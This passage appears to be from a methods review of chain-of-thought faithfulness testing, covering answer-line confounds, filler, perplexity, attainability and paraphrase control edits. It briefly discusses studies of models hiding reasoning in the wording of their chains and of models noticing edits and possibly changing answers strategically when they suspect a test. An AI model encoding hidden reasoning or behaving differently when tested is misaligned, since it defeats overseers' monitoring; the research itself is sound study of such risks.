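The gap was much smaller in Garcia's test on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.35 with the last step deleted, and to 0.29 with it corrupted. Perhaps the earlier steps of those chains did not contain the exact words of the answer, whereas the pen chain contains 81 in its second line.

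Garcia's GSM8K experiment does not replicate Lanham and colleagues' protocol, although Garcia describes it as a replication. In their test with added mistakes, the model regenerates the rest of the chain after the mistake. This usually removes the original answer line, so Garcia's result can't be applied directly to their scores.

### Varying the reasoning and the answer line separately

Garcia's most convincing experiment varies the reasoning and the answer line independently, with 300 problems in each condition. These are the 3B model's accuracies:

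| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the answer line was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered performance by only 5 points. An experimenter who corrupted the multiplication in the pen chain but left "The answer is 81" in place would therefore probably see no change, and might conclude that the model ignores its calculations. Leaving the answer line intact can thus make the other steps look unimportant, while corrupting it can make the last step look like the place where the model calculates.

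When the answer line was wrong, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 38 points. Garcia emphasises the 5-point drop when it was correct and concludes that the answer text dominates. But if only the answer line mattered, the two accuracies in the right-hand column would be about equal, as Garcia predicted. The gap between 0.40 and 0.02 shows that the model uses the reasoning, and that a correct answer line mostly hides this. This is a large interaction in the sense of the previous section, so a single number can't describe the effect of corrupting the reasoning.

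Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same pattern with 150 problems per condition: 1.00 and 0.35 with correct reasoning, and 0.99 and 0.05 with wrong reasoning.

Most of the errors were flips to target, in which the model gave the wrong answer stated in the answer line. When the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, the 3B model did this 56% of the time. The model relies on the answer line in the sense that its output depends on the answer written there, but this isn't evidence about where it does the arithmetic.

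The source of the chain made little difference. Garcia had the 3B model write its own chains, kept the 147 that reached the right answer, and gave each back to the model with a line stating a wrong answer. The model followed that line 69% of the time, compared with 63% in a similar test on ready-made chains.

Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was at the end of the chain, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. This suggests that the model wasn't copying just any answer it saw. Garcia's results don't show whether it favours the most recent text or has learned that the last line of a solution holds the answer. The base 7B model, which has no instruction tuning, followed the wrong line even more often, 90% of the time, so instruction tuning is not the main cause.

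### Chains without an answer line

If step-ablation tests detect where a chain states its answer, then chains that never state it should show a different pattern. Garcia tested this on 60 synthetic problems whose chains assign the important quantities to named variables in the early steps and never state the final answer. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) scored 0.80 with the intact chain, 0.03 with the first third corrupted, and 0.70 with the last third corrupted. On GSM8K, corrupting the last third lowered the same model's score the most.

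Garcia presents this as a complete reversal and says that the most sensitive position always corresponds to the region that encodes the answer. But on the synthetic problems, the sensitive region held the quantities needed to work out the answer, not the answer itself. This is arguably good news for step-ablation tests, because the test detected that the model relied heavily on the content of its early steps when it had no answer line to copy.

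The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the synthetic problems differ from GSM8K in much more than the answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B scored only 0.18 on them with the chain and 0.08 without it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so the model fails the question-only control.

Phi-3-mini passes the control on both datasets, but on GSM8K it scored only 0.34 when given a correct chain with a correct answer line, and 0.90 when Garcia replaced that line with a neutral sentence. Garcia suggests that the answer text sometimes overrode the model's reasoning. That can't explain the low score, because copying the correct answer would have helped. A problem with how the model wrote its answers, or with how the scoring program read them, seems more likely.

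### Larger models

Larger models followed wrong answer lines less often. Qwen 2.5 models, each tested on 100 GSM8K problems, followed them 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia also reports a rate of 100% at 7 billion, but that test used a more forceful wrong line and counted an answer of −520 as a match for 520. The rate falls to 30% when only exact matches are counted.

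Size is not the only factor. Two other models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed the wrong line 30% and 48% of the time, though Garcia ran the Qwen3-14B test on a different set of problems.

The step-ablation effect also weakens with model size, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's score by 17 points when the chain had an answer line and by 2 points when it didn't. Garcia reports that the effect disappears at 32 billion parameters, but tested that model only on chains without an answer line, where the smaller models also lost little. Confirming the claim would require the same test on chains with an answer line. The 32B model followed wrong answer lines 1% of the time, which suggests that it would lose little in that test.

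Qwen3-8B fits Garcia's account less well. On 100 standard chains, its score did not drop when Garcia corrupted any third, including the last. With the answer line replaced, corrupting the last third lowered its score by nearly 3 points. Garcia counts this as further support, but the account predicts that replacing the answer line should make the model less sensitive to the corruption, and it became slightly more sensitive. Garcia ran the test with the model's thinking mode on, so it may have worked through each problem again before answering.

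Garcia tested no closed commercial models and no models above 32 billion parameters. The trend suggests that the strongest models would rarely follow a wrong answer line. But a correct answer line could still hide their use of other steps, because a model that checks the line against its own reasoning would still answer 81 when the two agree.

### A placeholder that changed the sign

Removing the answer line is itself an edit and can cause errors. In one attempt, Garcia replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then got the sign wrong in 94 of 100 answers, as if it had answered −81 to the pen question, before Garcia had corrupted any of the reasoning. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.16, apparently because the corruption also disrupted the placeholder. The same placeholder caused 58 sign errors in 100 answers from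 Phi-3-mini.

A second placeholder, "The calculation above gives the result.", raised the 7B model's accuracy to 0.273, still far below its 0.606 with the original answer line. In Garcia's comparison of matched problems, the model solved 197 with the line and failed 121 of them without it. Garcia takes this as evidence that those 121 problems depended on the line.

Many of the 121 failures were probably sign errors as well. When Garcia removed the answer line from a separate set of 200 problems, the 7B model scored 0.320, and 134 of its 136 errors were the right number with the wrong sign. Ignoring signs, it scored 0.99, so it could evidently get the answer from the reasoning alone.

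Garcia tried to address this by looking only at the 76 problems that the 7B model solved both with the answer line and with the second placeholder. Among these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and about 11 without it. This supports the main claim, but Garcia chose these problems after seeing the results and rightly treats the comparison as secondary evidence.

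In the notation of the previous section, the first placeholder was a control edit with a very large disturbance D′. Garcia noticed this because the accuracy was implausibly low and the wrong answers had an obvious pattern. A placeholder that caused only ten sign errors would have been easier to miss. Experimenters should run a placeholder on its own before combining it with any other edit, and read the wrong answers as well as count them.

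### Related evidence

No one seems to have directly replicated Garcia's experiments yet, but other work is relevant to them. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's chain, a tenth at a time. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, models were tested at successive points in the chain. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of those that became correct did so only at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% did so before that point. This supports Garcia's concern about fixed-remainder tests on hard mathematics, and suggests that it applies less to tests in which the model writes the rest of the chain. It isn't conclusive evidence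 that the models copied the answer, because the last calculation and the stated answer may fall in the same tenth of the chain.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that draw on specialist knowledge, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the chain stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to knowledge the weaker models already had, which a question-only control would detect.

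Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, appear to contradict Garcia. They took chains for three sets of multiple-choice questions and removed every sentence they detected that stated the answer. Accuracy did not change detectably on two sets and fell by about half a point on the third. They conclude that copying the answer does not explain why chains help.

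The two findings are compatible, because a model can copy the answer line when it is there and work from the other steps when it isn't. Garcia's 3B model also did well without the line. Wang and Wei show that their models did not need the line, but they don't show whether a correct one would hide damage elsewhere in the chain. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. This suggests that wrong answer text has less influence in some settings than Garcia's results imply, though scattered words are a weaker cue than a sentence that states the answer.

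### Garcia's three requirements

Garcia proposes that every such study run a question-only control, describe where its chains state the answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn.

The question-only control guards against mistaking a model that ignores the chain for one that doesn't need a particular step. Garcia asks that accuracy be significantly higher with the chain than without it. This is a weak test, because with enough problems even a 1-point difference is significant. Checking individual problems as well is safer. Garcia did this for the 32B model, which solved 30 of 100 problems without a chain. On the other 70, it still got 93% right when the answer line was wrong, so its resistance to wrong answer lines did not come only from problems it could solve unaided.

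Describing the format helps the experimenter avoid mistaking the answer line for a calculation. The experimenter should search the whole chain for the answer, because deleting a final sentence that matches "The answer is" leaves earlier mentions in place. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models trained on another model's chains give the correct answer in the first fifth of their own. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they did so in over a third of chains, and more often when the model that wrote the training chains had seen the answer. Some of these mentions may be coincidences, since an answer that is a small number can appear for other reasons.

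A study can also separate the answer line from the steps it tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* treats the line that begins "Final answer" as a separate unit, even when the model can lay out the rest of its reasoning in any way.

Corrupting every part of the chain guards against calling one position special without having tested the others, but it does not by itself solve the problem of the answer line. In Garcia's first experiment, the last third of the standard chains still seemed most important when all three thirds were tested, and the pattern changed only when Garcia repeated the test without the answer line. Garcia recommends repeating the test this way as part of applying the three requirements, and this is probably the most useful step. Even then, a difference between positions may not be due to the content of the steps, since von Recum and colleagues found that damage near the start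 of a chain tends to do more harm than damage later.

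## Choosing the edit and measuring how unusual it makes the text

Once the experimenter knows that the model needs the chain and where it states the answer, they decide how to edit the chain. The common edits all remove a step's content but leave different things in its place.

| Edit | What it removes | What it adds | Typical artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The step | A gap | Later lines refer to missing text, or restate the deleted result |
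| Truncation with a forced answer | Everything after the cut | A request to answer early | The model has to answer partway through a calculation |
| Filler | The step's wording | Dots or a stock phrase | Repetitive text that chains rarely contain |
| Corruption | The true content | A false statement | The model copies the error, corrects it or runs into a contradiction |

Deleting "12 x 8 = 96" tests whether the model can do without the line, while changing the 96 to 86 tests whether it follows the line. A model can follow a step that it doesn't need, so the same model, writing the rest of the chain itself, could answer 81 after the deletion and 71 after the corruption.

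Corrupted steps vary a lot in quality. Lanham and colleagues wanted plausible mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, had a small model replace one word with its opposite "such that it makes no sense anymore". If the answer changes after such an edit, the tested model may have followed the false statement or may have failed to make sense of the text. A slightly wrong number is a better choice, especially if it implies a particular wrong answer.

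Where a truncation falls affects how unusual the text becomes. Lanham and colleagues cut only between sentences. Zaman and Srivastava cut off a third of each explanation, which can leave a sentence unfinished, and they suspect that the unfamiliar text distorted their results. The request for an answer can also be unfamiliar. A model that normally finishes its reasoning before answering may do badly when interrupted, so the request should resemble the way it usually introduces its answers.

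### Filler tests

In the filler test by Lanham and colleagues, rows of dots never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on some tasks, perhaps because they are off-distribution. The test was meant to show whether extra tokens help by themselves, and any accuracy lost because the dots are unusual could have hidden a small benefit. When researchers use the same test to measure reliance on the chain, that loss makes reliance look greater than it is.

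Researchers still use it that way. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a method for making chains more faithful, replaces the chain with dots on 500 questions and scores the model as follows:

FT = (number of questions on which the answer changes) / 500

Training that made a model easier to confuse with dots would raise its score, which is meant to measure how much the model relies on its chain. A simple check is to compare the answers after filler with those after an empty chain. If the dots change many more answers than the empty chain does, they are probably causing errors of their own. *CASE* also uses an early-answering test that starts from an empty chain, so this comparison would need no new runs.

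These tests are hard to evaluate because nobody can look up a model's true reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava address this by giving a model false facts. They might tell one copy of the model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, and a test that guesses at random will do this half the time.

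In the February 2025 version of *A Causal Lens*, the filler test ranked the faithful explanation higher on 82% of fact-checking questions with Qwen 2.5-7B, but on only 28% with Gemma 2 9B. For early answering, the figures were 75% and 42%. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than guessing.

A rate of 28% means that the test usually picked the wrong explanation, possibly because the score measures how far the model's confidence moves when dots replace the explanation. An explanation that contradicts the facts in the prompt may push the model away from its answer, so removing it would change the model's confidence a lot. The test would then correctly detect that the explanation influenced the model, but that doesn't show the explanation was faithful.

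Zaman and Srivastava originally replaced every character of the explanation with three dots, which produces a very long row of dots. In a later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they replace the whole chain with a single "..." and credit their earlier work with showing that filler gives more reliable measurements when it doesn't repeat. The revised version of *A Causal Lens* ranks the filler test best overall. A single "..." is more useful for replacing one step, because replacing the whole chain with it makes the test almost the same as the question-only control.

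The choice of filler matters because researchers draw strong conclusions from the result. In the later paper, Zaman and Srivastava study chains that other researchers would call unfaithful because a hint in the question changed the answer and the chain didn't mention it. They count such a chain as faithful if replacing it with "..." changes the answer again. By this standard, more than 20% of the chains were faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. This is reasonable evidence that the chains had some influence, but it doesn't show that the influence came from the content of any particular step.

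Zaman and Srivastava also found that recording how far the model's confidence moves works much better than recording only whether the answer changes. With Qwen 2.5-7B on the fact-checking questions, the filler test's success rate was 82% when they measured confidence and under 1% when they measured only answer changes. Much of this gap comes from ties. If the answer stays the same whichever explanation is removed, both explanations score zero, and Zaman and Srivastava count that as a failure. But an experimenter who edits a single step will see many such ties, and the model's confidence may reveal an effect that the answer doesn't.

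### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every token in a text has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

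An experimenter with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the perplexity of a chain of thought before and after an edit. A large rise suggests that the edit has made the text off-distribution.

### Attainability and the core of a chain

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues used perplexity to limit how many steps they could delete from a chain. They tested five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, HARP and MATH-500. For each chain, they looked for a small group of steps that would still lead the model to the right answer without making the text too improbable.

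They chose deletion because replacing many steps at once would introduce side effects from the replacement text and require a capable model to write it.

Their first measure is sufficiency. They give the model the remaining steps, prompt it for an answer straight away, and sample five answers. Sufficiency is the share that are correct. This is not enough on its own, because the single line "The answer is 81" would be sufficient if the model copied it. They therefore add a second measure, attainability, which is based on how probable the remaining steps are given the question:

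Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(o)] / [PPL(a) − PPL(o)]

Here T is the shortened chain, o is the full chain, and a is the correct answer stated immediately after the question. Attainability is 1 for the full chain and 0 for the bare answer. If the full chain has a perplexity of 1.25, the bare answer 11.25 and the shortened chain 2.25, the shortened chain's attainability is 1 − (2.25 − 1.25)/(11.25 − 1.25) = 0.9.

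Nikankin and colleagues require sufficiency and attainability to each be at least 0.8. For sufficiency, at least four out of five answers must be correct. For attainability, deletion can move the text up to a fifth of the way from the model's own chain to an answer with no reasoning, which is quite a loose limit.

They also filter the chains before deleting anything, keeping a problem only if the model solves it with a chain and fails at least four times out of five without one. This applies a question-only control to each problem, as recommended in the previous section.

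Next, they remove steps that give the answer away. A step counts as a shortcut if it contains the final answer in the required format or a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", or if the model can usually answer correctly from that step alone. They then check that the rest of the chain is still sufficient, and drop the problem if it isn't.

This last filter excludes many chains. It reduced the number of HARP problems from 2,808 to 938 for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 3,578 to 2,430 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the excluded chains, the model may have relied on sentences that stated the answer, or removing several sentences at once may have disrupted it. The results therefore describe only the chains that pass the filter, which are a minority for most of the models.

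Finally, they cut each chain after the earliest point where the model could already give the right answer. This discards later checking and repetition. On average, they kept 34% to 64% of the chain, depending on the model and dataset.

They then ranked the steps by their influence on later steps, which they estimated from the model's internal calculations. They deleted steps one at a time, starting with the least influential, and restored a step if deleting it brought either measure below 0.8. The remaining steps, which they call the core, made up 18–31% of the shortened chain on average. When they deleted steps in random order, the core was only slightly larger, at 22–33%. When they used a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text, the core was 31–43%.

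Most steps are removable, but the model may still have used them when it wrote its answer. If the experimenter deletes "12 x 8 = 96" from the pen chain, the model could still read the 96 in the next line. If the experimenter deletes "96 - 15 = 81" instead, the model could do the subtraction itself. If the model can't solve the problem with both lines gone, the core will contain whichever one the experimenter tried to delete second. Random deletion worked nearly as well, which makes it plausible that many chains have more than one possible core.

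Nikankin and colleagues also edited single steps and left the rest of the chain intact. They deleted the step, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler made from the phrase "Let me think...", or edited the model's internal values. In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully changed sufficiency, which they attribute to the redundancy already mentioned. But they measured sufficiency with five sampled answers, so it could change only in increments of 20 percentage points and could easily miss a small effect.

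The edits changed the model's internal values at later steps. Deletion and filler generally changed them more than paraphrase did, but where one edit had a large effect, the others tended to as well. Since a paraphrase keeps a step's meaning, some of the effect of deletion may come from disturbing the text rather than from removing content.

In a long chain, deleting one step can be expected to leave the answer unchanged, even if the step matters. Deleting every step that contains the same information can give a more informative result.

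### Surprise just after the cut

Attainability can miss the effect of a single edit because perplexity is an average over the whole text. A deletion mainly makes the words just after the cut less predictable, and averaging over a long chain can hide this.

Suppose a shortened chain has 200 tokens. One token, just after a cut, has a probability of 0.001, and all the others have a probability of 0.8. The chain's perplexity is 1.29, compared with 1.25 if every token had a probability of 0.8. With the same reference values as before, its attainability is 0.996, far above the threshold. The chain would need 29 such improbable tokens for its attainability to fall below 0.8.

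A threshold test by Nikankin and colleagues is consistent with this. On MATH-500, the size of the core barely changed when they set the attainability threshold at 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, and grew only at 0.99. They take this to mean that the strictest threshold kept steps the model didn't need, only because those steps made the text more probable. It could also mean that the looser thresholds rarely prevented a deletion, even one that left an awkward gap.

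A better measure for a step-ablation test would be the perplexity of the first few tokens after the cut. In a fixed-remainder design, those tokens are the same before and after the edit, so the experimenter can compare their perplexity with and without the step. In the example, the first five tokens after the cut have a perplexity of 4.76 without the step. If each had a probability of 0.8 with the step present, their perplexity would be 1.25, so removing the step would make it 3.8 times as high. This proposal rests on arithmetic, not on a published experiment, and the best number of tokens is an open question. Reporting the result for several lengths, such as 5, 10 and 20 tokens, would show whether the choice matters.

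The measure also can't separate surprise caused by an unusual edit from surprise caused by missing content, whatever length is chosen. After "12 x 8 = 96" is removed, the model may give the 96 in the next line a low probability because it no longer has the product. The test is supposed to detect that effect, so the experimenter shouldn't discard every edit that causes a jump in surprise, or subtract the jump from the result. It is safer to use the measure to choose between edits that remove the same content. If deleting the line causes a large jump and replacing it with a short neutral sentence causes a small one, the neutral sentence is probably the better edit.

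When the model regenerates the rest of the reasoning after an edit, it will usually assign that text a high probability whatever the edit was. The experimenter should therefore measure the probability of the inserted words instead. In "12 x 8 = 86", for example, nearly all the improbability comes from the wrong number. Having the model write the replacement is one way to keep the inserted words from being too improbable.

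### Whether models notice the edits

Another way to judge an edit is to ask the model whether anyone has changed its chain of thought. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. One concern was that a model that noticed an edit might infer that it was being tested and change its answers strategically.

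Napa and colleagues edited half of the chains, so a model guessing whether its chain had been edited would be right 50% of the time. In early experiments, they did not warn the models that their chains might have been edited, and the models did no better than chance. Adding a warning to the instructions raised accuracy modestly above chance, though often not by a statistically significant amount. Even after a drastic edit, deleting the second half of the chain, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing.

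Napa and colleagues changed the first half of a chain, let the model write the rest, and told it to mention in its reasoning any change it suspected. For the edits they also asked the model to detect in a finished chain, accuracy was usually similar or lower when the model reported them while reasoning. They suggest that models may be worse at following instructions in their reasoning than in their final answers.

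The models detected edits to another model's chain about as well as edits to their own, with no significant differences. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting odd reasoning in general, not departures from their own style.

In a further test, the models were given the type of edit and had to find the one edited step. On MMLU-Pro questions, they located a deleted or paraphrased step with low single-digit accuracy. A random guess in a 50-step chain would be right 2% of the time. They were much better at finding an inserted step unrelated to the problem, with accuracy from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. In a related experiment, the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the text before it, and accuracy at detecting edits fell to well below chance.

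Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of the question, an informal forum post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). According to Napa and colleagues, Cywiński's group tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500 and found that the models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

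These results make it less likely that open models recognise a typical step-ablation test and deliberately change their answers. The edits may still affect the models' behaviour, because an edit can change an answer even if the model doesn't recognise it as an edit. For example, Garcia's placeholder sentence caused sign errors, which a model can make without suspecting tampering.

A model can also react to the edited text without concluding that someone else wrote it. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the models expressed more doubt after most of the seven kinds of edit, although nobody had asked them to look for changes. The same models might have failed to say that anyone had edited the chain if asked directly.

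To learn whether an edit disturbs the model, an experimenter should therefore measure how the model behaves afterward, such as how often it starts again and how much longer its reasoning becomes. Asking the model about the edit directly is still useful for catching the most obvious edits. If a model can point to the inserted sentence 89.5% of the time, that sentence is a poor choice for a test that depends on the text looking normal.

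The findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Napa and colleagues expect those models to be the best at detecting edits, but could not test this because the developers don't let outside users insert text into the models' reasoning.

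## Comparing the edit with paraphrases and other control edits

An experimenter can use a control edit to estimate how many answers changed because the target edit made the text unusual. Measuring how unusual the text became does not show this. The control edit should disturb the chain about as much as the target edit does while leaving the tested content in place. Suppose deleting "12 x 8 = 96" changes the answer in 40 of 100 runs. The deletion is weak evidence that the model used the multiplication if a control edit changes the answer in 38 runs, and much stronger evidence if the control edit changes it in 3.

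This is the subtraction described earlier, and it depends on the same assumptions, most importantly that the two edits disturb the model equally. In the experiments below, choosing a different control could change an estimated effect more than threefold or reverse its sign.

### Building a control edit

The pen chain is too short to allow every kind of control, so suppose it began with an extra line, "Pens often come in boxes", which isn't needed for the sum.

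| Control edit | Example | What it holds constant | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the target step | "Twelve boxes of eight pens make 96 pens" replaces "12 x 8 = 96" | The step's meaning and position | Style and length; there is no gap or contradiction |
| Delete an irrelevant step | "Pens often come in boxes" is gone | The missing line and, if the two steps match, its length and rough position | Whether later lines depend on the deleted one |
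| Cut at a neighbouring step | The chain stops one step earlier or later | The early request for an answer, and nearly all the text before it | What the steps between the two cuts contain |

The right control depends on the edit being tested. A paraphrase most closely matches a corruption, since both replace the step's wording. It is a poor match for a deletion because a paraphrase leaves no step missing. Removing an irrelevant step of about the same length matches a deletion better. For a truncation, a suitable control is cutting the reasoning off at a neighbouring point, because both cuts make the model answer partway through its reasoning.

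The two edits should also be close together in the chain, so that the effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect of content.

Some disturbances are hard to reproduce in a control edit. Changing 96 to 86 in the pen chain creates a contradiction with the next line, which a paraphrase doesn't do. The experimenter could add a control that makes the irrelevant line false, such as "Pens never come in boxes", without changing the arithmetic. Deletions have a similar problem. Deleting the multiplication leaves the 96 at the start of the next line unexplained, while deleting the line about boxes creates no such gap. A closer control would delete an irrelevant line that another irrelevant line refers back to, though few chains are likely to contain such a pair.

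### A paraphrase test built for another purpose

Lanham and colleagues included a paraphrase test in their 2023 paper to check whether a model might encode helpful information in the wording or punctuation of its chain that human readers could not see. Training could encourage this if it rewarded correct answers while implicitly penalising length, or if it created an incentive to disguise some of the reasoning. If the wording carried such information, paraphrasing the chain should lower accuracy.

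A language model paraphrased the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the model under test wrote the rest of the chain and answered the question. Whole chains were not paraphrased, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model under test would simply have repeated it. The paraphrasing model was not shown the question, to keep it from steering the reasoning towards the right answer.

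Accuracy with paraphrased chains closely matched accuracy with the originals on almost all tasks, and the number of sentences paraphrased made little difference. This is good evidence against hidden encoding in that model. It is weaker evidence that paraphrasing doesn't disturb a model, because individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, accuracy would not change if paraphrasing made five right answers in 100 wrong and five wrong answers right.

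For the same reason, the published paraphrase result can't serve as a baseline for the test with added mistakes. That test counts how often the answer differs from the original, whereas the paraphrase test reports accuracy. The paraphrase also changes more text, because it rewords every sentence up to the chosen point, while an added mistake alters only one. On ARC Easy, a paraphrase could hardly have lowered accuracy anyway, because the model barely needed its chain of thought to answer correctly.

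Lanham and colleagues' example also shows how a paraphrase can lose content. The original chain compares light with sound, concludes that their only similarity is that both are waves, and names choice (C). The paraphrase keeps most of the comparison but ends by saying that light and sound differ in many ways, and never names a choice. Using it as a control edit would remove the answer line by accident.

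### Paraphrase compared with noise and false steps

Von Recum and colleagues compared a paraphrase with six other edits on a much larger scale. They made each edit at five points in the chain, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. They used 600 mathematics problems and generated eight continuations of each edited chain, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model. They also used smaller sets of science and logic problems.

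The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems. The averages are unweighted means over the nine models.

| Edit | Average, edit at 10% | Average, edit at 90% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, edit at 10% | QwQ-32B, edit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | 86.5% | 96.3% | 81.3% | 99.1% |
| Correct step by another model | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
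| Encyclopedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 84.7% |
| False step | 95.3% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Invented mathematical fact | 96.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Start of an unrelated chain | 86.2% | 93.5% | 91.8% | 96.6% |

An early paraphrase, which was supposed to be harmless, did more damage on average than a false step or random characters. Only the start of an unrelated chain did as much damage, and its average is low mainly because one model, EXAONE-Deep-32B, fell to 49%.

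An early paraphrase lowered the scores of six of the nine models by 6 to 19 points compared with a correct step written by another model. The other three, including QwQ-32B, lost less than 1 point. An experimenter therefore can't use a paraphrase baseline from a study of a different model.

With edits at 10%, average accuracy was about 9 points higher after the false step than after the paraphrase. Using the paraphrase as the baseline would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that the false step helped.

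The correct step written by another model is a better control. That model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also wrote the false step, and both prompts asked for a single next step, so the two edits have the same position and differ mainly in whether the step is true. Average accuracy was less than 1 point lower with the false step than with the correct one. For the weakest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 3.5 points lower when the edit came early in the chain and 2.9 points lower when it came late.

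Even this match is imperfect, since only a correct next step moves the solution forward. The small effect also doesn't mean the models ignored the false steps, since they may have corrected them.

### How much the paraphrase rewrote

Six of the seven edits affect only the last step before the cut, while the paraphrase rewrites everything up to the cut. When the cut is at the 90% mark, nearly the whole chain is in another model's words. The paraphrase results therefore can't show the effect of rewording one step, which a single-step test needs.

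The amount of rewriting doesn't seem to explain the damage, though. Paraphrasing the first tenth of a chain hurt accuracy far more than paraphrasing the first nine-tenths. Most kinds of edits do less harm late in the chain, but the accuracy gap between paraphrasing and using a correct step from another model also narrowed, from about 10 points to about 2. A plausible reason is that after an early paraphrase the model still has most of the reasoning to write, and it continues in the style it has been given.

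That style is less cautious, because paraphrasing roughly halved the expressions of doubt. In one example from von Recum and colleagues, the original chain includes a question about whether there might be a simpler approach than splitting a number into digits. The paraphrase replaces this with a flat statement that the number can be used directly. This turns a tentative idea into a decision, so arguably the content changed along with the wording.

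Von Recum and colleagues think the loss of doubt explains the loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on the logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after each edit. The share of problems that a model solved in most of its continuations rose by 3 percentage points when "Wait" followed an early paraphrase, compared with 0.6 points when it followed a correct step by another model. This supports their explanation, but the gain is small compared with the losses on mathematics, and the two sets of problems may not be comparable.

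The effect on length also varied among models. The table gives the change in the length of the chain relative to the original.

| Model | Paraphrase | False step | Random characters | Encyclopedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −62% | +10% | +6% | +54% |
| QwQ-32B | −44% | +16% | +6% | +167% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +238% | +18% | +78% | +158% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +331% | +390% | +502% | +625% |

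Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less after a paraphrase, and all nine wrote more after a false step. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing shortens reasoning. This is true of most of the models, but the other two wrote so much more after a paraphrase that the average change across all nine was an increase of about 28%.

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least four times as much after every edit, even a correct step, so the paraphrase probably had little to do with the increase. The paraphrase is more likely to have affected Llama-Nemotron-8B, whose chains grew by 9% after a correct step but by 238% after a paraphrase. Its accuracy also fell. QwQ-32B wrote much less after a paraphrase but lost almost no accuracy. Shorter, less cautious reasoning may explain some models' errors, but it can't be the whole explanation.

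Von Recum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish edited chains from unedited ones using the models' activations. The classifiers detected paraphrases with 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most other edits. Paraphrasing the whole chain so far is therefore a substantial disturbance. It also differs from the disturbance it is meant to estimate, because it makes the model less doubtful, while a false step makes it more doubtful.

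### Cutting at a neighbouring step

The control in a truncation test can be a cut at a nearby step or at a random one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both controls on the same chains in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* and got very different effect sizes.

One study tested whether a model settles on its answer at the point where its chain of thought states it. At the end of each step, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer using the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal values into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, and compared that with whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps.

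They sorted the mismatches into five categories, which can overlap:

- In *confabulated steps*, the probability hardly moves while the text goes on reasoning, so the model seems to have already settled on an answer. These made up 58.0% of the mismatches.
- In *hidden reasoning*, the probability jumps between one step and the next, but the text shows no matching change in whether it has stated the answer. These made up 19.9%.
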